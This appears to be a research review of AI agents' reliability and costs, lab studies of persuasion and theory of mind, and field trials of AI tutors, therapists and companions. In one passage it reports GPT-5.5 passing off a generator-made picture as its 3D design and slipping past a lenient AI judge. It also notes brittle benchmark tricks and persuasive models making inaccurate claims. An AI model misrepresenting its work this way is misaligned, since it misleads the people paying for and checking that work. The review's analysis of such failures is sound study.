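Small differences in reliability become large ones in a long job. Suppose an agent closes a small firm's monthly accounts in 50 steps, from matching invoices to calculating the tax, and a mistake in any step spoils the result. If errors are independent, an agent with 95% accuracy per step gets the whole job right 8% of the time. That rises to 61% of the time with 99% accuracy per step, and 95% of the time with 99.9%. The same arithmetic makes all-or-nothing test scores rise steeply.

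Now suppose the agent's error rate per step halves every six months.

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.63% | 0.31% | 0.16% |
| Whole job right | 8% | 28% | 53% | 73% | 86% | 92% |

An occasional chat user would barely notice the model's accuracy per step rise from 97.5% to 99.7%. For the firm, the same improvement raises the share of correct accounts from 28% to 86% in a year and a half. If the owner won't use an agent that gets the accounts wrong more than one month in five, the firm will go without one for a year and a half and start using one within the following six months.

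The date is later for longer jobs. If a job has 500 steps instead of 50, even 99.9% accuracy per step gives a success rate of only 61%. To keep the same success rate, a job ten times as long needs an error rate per step about ten times as low. This may be one reason why agents that seem impressive over an hour can seem disappointing over a week.

### When somebody checks the work

In most jobs, a single mistake doesn't ruin the result. A bookkeeper who enters an invoice twice usually finds out when the totals don't match, and many small mistakes never matter. If a check catches four out of five errors and somebody fixes them, an agent with 95% accuracy per step does as well as an unchecked agent with 99%. On a 50-step task, its chance of producing correct accounts rises from 8% to 61%. A check that catches 49 out of 50 errors raises that chance to 95%.

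Starting again can also work if someone can recognise a correct result. If each attempt has a 61% chance of success, two independent attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success, and three give 94%. Real attempts are less independent than this, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed, and retrying doesn't help with a problem the model always gets wrong.

Another model would be the cheapest way to check an agent's work, but it may miss the same things. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. It was far too lenient on newer ones, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator rather than from its crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at it, which agents are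 bad at. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether an agent's work is worth paying for.

In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

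Roles change more gradually when people check the agent's work. At 95% accuracy per step, the firm's bookkeeper would find two or three mistakes in each set of accounts and would have to read every line. At 99%, there would be an average of one mistake in every two sets, and at 99.9%, one in every 20. The agent could start as an assistant whose work the bookkeeper reads in full, and the bookkeeper could gradually check less as its accuracy improves. But a bookkeeper who finds only one mistake in 20 months may stop checking carefully.

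### What the work costs

OpenAI estimated that models did GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. As The Decoder points out, that counts only the model's running time and the price of using it. An employer also pays for checking, and for a person to redo the failures:

expected cost = AI + checking + (1 − p) × human cost

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds. If a task costs $400 when a person does it, an agent costs $20 and succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work costs $60, the expected cost of using the agent is $296. The agent saves money even though it fails more often than not. If the check costs $200, the expected cost rises to $436, and the employer would do better without the agent.

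The AI can also be expensive. The Center for AI Safety budgeted up to $150 per freelance project for Fable 5, when the median project was worth $200. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices.

Even so, cost doesn't seem to limit agents on most tasks. Redwood Research analysed METR's data and found that the cost of a successful AI attempt, as a share of the human cost, had not risen across successive leading models. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost. However, the cost ratio covers only successful attempts, so it leaves out what an employer pays for failures and checks. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a similar pattern at METR, where agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, and spending more on them soon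 stops helping.

METR (2026) defined a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as little time as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

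To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six models work alone, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and experiments.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, roughly what a person achieves with one or two contributions.

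The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' ideas good enough to adopt, though he described most of them as fiddling with settings. Others were brittle tricks, such as stopping the training as soon as the loss reached the target. But he admired one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data that the model had found by studying how long each training step took.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain costs a person only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR did not test any model newer than Opus 4.8. A contest with a single number to improve also suits agents better than most research does.

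METR also did not measure people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use agents. It expects a person who uses an agent well to do better than either would alone, but notes that people have sometimes done worse with AI help than without it.

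## Laboratory tests of social abilities

Most benchmarks of professional work measure the quality of a finished product. Advisers, companions and colleagues may also need to change people's minds, work out what they believe, comfort them or work with them on a task. Researchers have tested these abilities in the laboratory, mostly in exchanges that last a few minutes. The evidence on how model size affects them is best for persuasion, because large experiments have compared models of very different sizes.

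### Persuasion and model size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write short messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 adults. A message from a model of average size moved readers' opinions by 5.8 percentage points towards the position it argued for. This effect grew smoothly with model size, by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

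Coherence was the closest thing to a threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each model on whether its messages were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody. After adjusting for this score, the researchers found that model size had no significant effect on persuasiveness. The best models already had the maximum score, so the researchers expected that bigger models would be little more persuasive, at least in written messages.

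*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults took part. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The table compares several ways to make a model more persuasive.

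| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The effect of compute was again smooth. It was clearest among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. The companies' own finished models, which differ in post-training, showed no reliable trend.

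The reply-picking model learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind most. With its help, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters became as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between a model's general capability and its success at changing people's opinions, which seems to conflict with the result above. But capability also depends on post-training, so both results can be right.

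### More claims, more errors

The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and many were wrong. Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.

By one estimate, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would also make 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (between six and seven) would be inaccurate. The average combination would make 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) would be inaccurate.

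The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. A Llama model told to make things up made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The errors are probably a side effect of producing many claims quickly. This is still a serious problem for an AI adviser, because a developer who rewards it for convincing clients could unintentionally make it less accurate.

### Debaters and fundraisers

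By 2026, AI could be more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world-champion debaters, who chose the issues, did paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
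|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

The debaters' coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

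The AI's advantage came mostly from the speed and volume of its writing, more than from any special insight into the person it was talking to. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the coached debaters matched it. Listeners' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

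In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with AI could get people to act, using a sample of 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Emphasizing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

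In the contest with experts, the last experiment asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21 pence. But the effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

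### What does Sam believe?

An AI may argue well but understand little about the person it is arguing with. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), which compared OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders, makes this point. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe, and psychologists often test it with false-belief tasks.

In one such task, a bag is full of popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag and reads the label but can't see inside. The model must complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag (popcorn) and another about what she tells a friend she has found before opening it (chocolate). To get both right, the model has to keep the facts separate from Sam's mistaken belief.

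In early 2023, Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* reported that models from before 2020 solved almost none of 40 theory-of-mind tasks, while a version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language, since nobody had trained the models for it.

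In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes that should have altered the answer, such as making the bag transparent or adding that Sam couldn't read. GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate, with a probability of 95% in the first case and 98% in the second. It gave the same answer even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a program gets 5 × 5 right but 213 × 261 wrong, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

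Kosinski replied that a few chosen failures don't show how often a model fails, and that a model might simply not understand transparency. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) gives the second point some support, because models' results depended on whether the story spelled out common inferences, such as those about transparency. Kosinski also made his test much stricter after criticism from reviewers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the revised version of his paper, each task included three controls in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four stories. A model had to give 16 correct answers to solve one task.

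The January 2022 model now solved 5% of the tasks, a version from November 2022 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%. Scoring was all-or-nothing, so if errors were independent, these results would require an accuracy of about 83%, 90% and 98% per answer. The real errors are probably not independent, and half the questions only check the facts of the story, but a fairly modest improvement could still have produced most of the jump. The two earlier models were both listed at 175 billion parameters, so the difference between them must have come from training.

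### Larger models and reasoning models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on 192 short passages. In each, someone moves an object while its owner is either present or away, and the model must predict where the owner thinks the object is. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing.

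These results suggest gradual improvement, but the analysis fitted a straight line, which would hide any bend in the trend. Size was only part of the explanation, since a model with 13 billion parameters outperformed one with 32 billion. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move.

Larger commercial models had already done better on other tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests from 2024 in which GPT-4 understood false beliefs as well as people did and irony better than they did.

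Reasoning models also handle most of Ullman's alterations. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on seven of them, with two questions per alteration. For five of the alterations, Claude fully answered all ten questions with reasoning on, but only four with it off.

Nearly every model still failed on the other two alterations. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes out, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. When Adu returns, he can see the flower. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Claude's remark also fits a simpler explanation, that the model recognised a famous puzzle and gave the usual answer.

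De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at an ability they already had, much as Yue and colleagues did for mathematics. Their set of altered stories was small, and newer models may do better. A tutor's task is also less clear-cut, because no story sets out the pupil's false belief. The tutor has to infer from a few wrong answers that, for example, the pupil thinks 1/8 is larger than 1/4 because 8 is larger than 4.

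### Mistaken for a person

In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a three-party version, in which the judge talks to a person and a model at the same time and must choose which one is human. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, 284 people each took part in eight five-minute rounds.

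*Who are you?* (2026) reports that judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of games. The researchers had told the model to play an introverted, nerdy student who knew internet culture. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 failed the test without such a persona. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on its instructions, which a scaling curve would not have shown.

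In an earlier test with one partner at a time, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. The two tests' designs are too different for their results to show a trend. Judges in another early test said they relied more on style and social or emotional traits than on intelligence, so a convincing manner may matter more than broad ability for passing as human.

A Finnish replication gave a similar result, although its researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games, in which judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to over two-thirds.

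People also seem to get better at spotting models with experience. A five-minute conversation with a stranger is an easy test for a model, because it doesn't have to remember last week's conversation or explain why it can never meet in person. Most of the roles discussed here don't require passing as human; a tutor, for example, can be openly artificial. The ability matters more for fraud and for companion apps whose users want to feel that someone is there.

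### Comfort with and without a label

People often find AI replies more comforting than human ones when they don't know who wrote them. The raters in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* were outsiders, though, and judging a reply isn't quite the same as being comforted by it. The article also describes an earlier experiment in which AI replies got better ratings for emotional support, but people felt more heard when they believed a person had replied. When both kinds of reply were labeled accurately, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

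In another experiment, everyone received AI-written replies, some of which were falsely labeled as written by a human. People rated those as more empathetic, though less so if they suspected that AI had edited them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, which describes this experiment, also reports the preference stated in its title. Users may therefore choose a person over a chatbot that writes better replies, but a person may not be available, especially in the middle of the night.

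Length may account for part of the AI's advantage. When Hackenburg's team made the AI write short, slow messages, people's ratings of how well it understood them fell by 6.8 points. People probably take a long, detailed reply as a sign of attention, whoever wrote it. These experiments compared finished chatbots with people, so they can't show whether the ability to comfort grows with model size or appeared suddenly.

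### Two agents on one program

Researchers at Stanford tested whether agents can also coordinate, as colleagues must, with *CooperBench* (2026), a set of more than 600 programming tasks. In each task, two agents work separately to add different features to the same software, and they can send each other messages. Each feature can be built on its own, but the two can conflict, for example if one agent renames a function that the other still uses.

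The agents' success rate was on average 30% lower when they worked together than when one agent did both jobs. The difference appeared on both easy and hard tasks, so programming difficulty can't fully explain it. The agents could write the code but didn't coordinate well enough to make the parts fit.

The comparison covers leading agents from around the start of 2026 and doesn't show how teamwork changes with model size. Later agents may coordinate better. But it shows that progress on solo tasks, such as those METR uses to measure time horizons, doesn't necessarily mean progress in teamwork. An agent that works with a person has one advantage, because the person can notice a conflict and ask about it.

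### A few minutes with a stranger

These experiments have a lot in common, even though they measure different things.

| Test | Length | Other party | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing political opinions | about 9 to 14 minutes | paid volunteer | an answer on a survey |
| Petition signing | about 7 minutes | paid volunteer | a signature |
| Fundraising | about 10 minutes | paid volunteer | up to £1 |
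| Three-party Turing test | 5 minutes | stranger | a correct guess |
| False-belief test | a short story | fictional character | nothing |
| CooperBench | one programming task | another agent | a test score |

Short, cheap exchanges let researchers recruit thousands of people and assign them at random, so the measured effects are convincing for those conditions. They are much weaker evidence about an adviser whom someone has trusted for a year, or a decision about a mortgage or a divorce. Trust could make an AI more persuasive than it is with strangers. It could also break down after the first piece of bad advice, but a ten-minute conversation is too short for people to discover that the advice was bad.

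Repetition could matter as much as persuasive skill. Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months, but it came from a brief conversation in a paid study. A companion app that talks to the same person every evening could return to a subject long before the effect wore off. None of these experiments tested such repetition.

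## Field trials of AI as tutor, therapist, companion and co-worker

Field trials put an AI system into schools, workplaces or people's daily lives for weeks or months and measure the effects on people. Tests of the model's abilities can't show these effects. A model may explain fractions perfectly, but pupils may never ask it anything, or may ask for the answer and stop working things out for themselves.

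In a randomised trial, researchers assign the AI at random. If the groups are large enough, they start out much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the AI or something introduced with it. Comparing people who use an AI tutor with people who don't isn't enough, because keen pupils may use it more and would have learned more anyway.

Education researchers usually report such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The main result normally covers everyone who was offered the AI, including those who ignored it. To estimate the effect on those who took part, researchers often use

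effect on participants = average effect / share who took part

This works only if the offer changes nothing for everyone else.

### Three AI tutors

Three trials published in 2026 reached very different results.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Struggling pupils in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| AI tutor | Gemini's Guided Learning | Khan Academy's Khanmigo | Study assistant based on GPT-4o |
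| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Who decided when to use it | The teacher | The pupil, during supervised practice | The student |
| Actual use | 69% reached 12 hours | Median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | 15% ever used it |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Remedial lessons, often with other software | Classes without the assistant |
| Outcome | Specially written maths test | Standard maths test | Final course grade |
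| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone, which randomly assigned some maths classes to spend half their lessons with Gemini. Teachers planned each lesson and wrote the opening prompts. After they introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing and the other taking notes. The class then discussed what it had learned. A monitor at each school charged the devices and dealt with technical faults.

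An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large for an eight-week trial because, by that conversion, a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations.

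Pupils who were already good at maths benefited most. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started equally far below average only about 0.06. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training alone can't explain the result. But the Gemini classes also got devices, pair work and a new lesson structure, and the trial can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the AI. Google acknowledges this and calls the teachers' contribution essential.

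In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose one or two grades in each participating Tennessee school to use Khan Academy's practice exercises and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Pupils could open it with one click but mostly had to decide for themselves whether to use it. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of the messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

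The gains were about what Khan Academy's exercises would produce without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low estimate 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. An earlier study of the same exercises without Khanmigo found 0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time best. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan emphasises 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year's participation. The formula above gives this figure by dividing the second-year effect, 0.084, by the 61% of assigned pupils who were still in the remedial programme. It measures the effect of the whole programme, so it doesn't show that Khanmigo contributed anything.

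### Lower grades from a tutor that few students opened

In their Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when they compared classes within the same course. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level. Students with access were also much less active on the university's online learning platform, and the estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

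However, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, only 14.63% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those opened it just once. The same article reports a loss of 4.12 points out of 100. If the assistant had harmed only its users, they would have lost about 28 points each on average, which is hard to believe for a tool that many of them opened only once.

So either the offer affected students who never took it up, or something else differed between the classes. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's provost suggests that an official AI assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable, and that students may then have turned to other chatbots. The findings also suggest that students went to office hours less and spent less time with instructors and other students. Chance is another possibility, because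 the trial randomised 30 instructors rather than 2,379 separate students. Course grades, unlike scores on an outside test, depend on the marker, so a few strict markers in one group could shift the average.

### Which explanations have been tested

The trials in the table are consistent with the idea that AI tutors work when teachers direct them, but they don't prove it, because none of them varied the teacher's role and they differed in many other ways. The pupils in Sierra Leone had few qualified teachers, while 14 of the 18 schools in Tennessee already used practice software with at least some of the comparison pupils. Such differences matter because an AI tutor has more room to help pupils who would otherwise get less support.

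The amount of use is an equally uncertain explanation. Google reports that each hour with Gemini added 0.016 standard deviations, but classes weren't randomly assigned different numbers of hours. The figure is essentially the average gain divided by the average use, about 15 hours, so it can't show that doubling the hours would double the gain.

*Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in which some primary-school pupils used an AI reading platform alone, while others had a human tutor beside them to keep them engaged. The tutors raised use by one to four minutes a week, but it remained low, and Oreopoulos and Low report that achievement did not improve. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, but pupils didn't write to it any more often.

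Other experiments have tested whether a tutor should withhold answers. Oreopoulos and Low describe one by Bastani and colleagues, in which school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. However, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that unrestricted access worked better for university students than making them read on their own first. The 334 students were preparing for an exam with money at stake, so they had a reason to learn the material. Bored younger pupils may need the restriction more. Khanmigo already withheld answers, which suggests that doing so can prevent harm without getting students to ask good questions.

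*Making AI Tutoring Productive* tested whether AI help adds anything to ordinary practice software. More than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district used the software, some with AI help and some without. Those with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. Oreopoulos and Low mention a companion experiment there in which AI help improved the answer to the next question, while the gain on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

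*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that university students gained 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. This is the most direct contrast with Maryland, where the university built one assistant for many courses and instructors only supplied the materials. But the comparison is between two separate trials, which measured different outcomes and probably used different models.

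A Stanford review covered by Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) found that only 52 of 1,686 papers were studies that could test cause and effect. AI that explained ideas or set practice problems generally led to better learning than AI that did the work, but neither helped consistently.

### A therapist with staff watching

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of an AI therapist. The researchers recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list.

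Being offered Therabot lowered depression scores by about 3.5 points on a 27-point scale, which is a large effect. Users improved by 6.1 points in four weeks, while people on the waiting list improved by 2.6 without any treatment. People often join a trial when they feel unusually bad, and many then recover somewhat on their own. The 51% drop in symptoms cited in news reports includes this recovery, so it is too high as an estimate of Therabot's effect. Anxiety and worries about weight also fell more among users, and the differences remained four weeks after the main treatment period.

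A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because the people on it get no attention and know they are missing out. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a self-help book, an ordinary chatbot, a weekly call from a volunteer or a human therapist.

*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists for 104 women with anxiety disorders living in war zones in Ukraine. Women who saw a therapist three times a week reported a fall in anxiety of 45% or 50%, depending on the questionnaire, while those who used the chatbot reported 30% or 35%. The study had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of either fall would have happened anyway. The therapy group improved more, but few people get three hours of therapy a week, especially during a war.

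A later trial by Woebot Health, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), compared a generative version of the company's chatbot with an older one that followed a script. After two weeks, the two groups were about equally satisfied. Two weeks is too short to judge a treatment, but the result is a reminder that more fluent software doesn't necessarily provide better therapy.

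The safety results of these trials partly reflect human supervision. Heinz and colleagues had staff review Therabot's conversations. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and stepped in 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, for example when the chatbot gave medical advice. These 28 interventions occurred among about 100 users, in a trial that screened out people at the highest risk. An app with a million users and the same rate of problems would need about 280,000 interventions, and the trial's results would not apply to the app without them.

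### Companions, assigned and chosen

Companionship is harder to study because researchers can tell people to talk to a chatbot but can't tell them to become attached to it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

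The assigned conditions made only modest differences. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than open-ended ones did. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

The finding that drew the most attention was that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness, a cause of it, or, probably, both. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may feel lonely and talk to the chatbot more, and long evenings with a chatbot may leave less time for friends. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of light use is good or bad for people overall.

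*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a set of trials with 3,532 people. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned people to different versions. People became most attached to a version with a moderate level of this behavior, and a very strong level put them off. A month of conversations produced signs of lasting attachment but no detectable benefit to mental or social health.

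A companion app developer that keeps whichever version users like best would tend to choose the one that creates the most attachment, whether or not it helps them. The trials also recruited volunteers. People who seek out an AI partner on their own may gain more than volunteers do, or may be more easily harmed, and we will learn little about either possibility from trials that assign companions to volunteers.

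### Programmers who thought they were faster

In METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

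The gap between the time programmers thought AI saved them and the measured effect is perhaps the most durable result, since it casts doubt on any survey that asks workers to estimate such savings. The slowdown itself applies to a narrow case, programmers who knew their software extremely well. They had little to gain from an assistant without that knowledge, and they spent time reading and correcting its suggestions.

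METR started a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, and their confidence interval also included zero.

METR itself considered these figures unreliable because some programmers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would cut five of them to 48 minutes and make no difference to the rest. AI would then save 30% of the total time, but if the programmer submitted only the five tasks on which it made no difference, the trial would show no saving.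 Lower pay may also have changed who took part, and some programmers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but couldn't say by how much.

### An assistant for teachers

Employers also want more from a co-worker than time saved. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a newer trial that measured the effect on students, the people the work was for. Alp Sungu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly gave some of 193 teachers at a private school chain in Turkey a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum. Over ten weeks, the teachers used it mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

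Pupils in the trial group found the lessons somewhat less enjoyable, interesting and important than pupils in the comparison group did. Average exam results didn't change, but where pupils had already been getting lower marks, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker teaching, results got worse. Outside examiners set the exams, so differences in marking can't explain this.

Sungu suspects that strong teachers treat the AI's text as a first draft, while weaker ones hand it out unchanged. The trial can't confirm this because nobody observed the lessons or examined the materials. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the result applies more to this assistant than to AI in general. Still, counting worksheets produced per hour would have made the assistant look like a success.

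### A better model or a better arrangement

By the time a trial is published, developers have usually replaced the model. Maryland tested an assistant based on GPT-4o in autumn 2025, after GPT-5 had come out, and published the results a year later. The programmers in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but when METR published its results in July 2025, o3 already had twice the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Therabot ran on open models from 2023.

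How much this matters depends on what caused the trial's result. A stronger model could well help programmers who lose time correcting bad suggestions, and METR's later figures offer some support for this, though they are unreliable. It would do much less for the 85% of Maryland students who never opened the assistant. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way.

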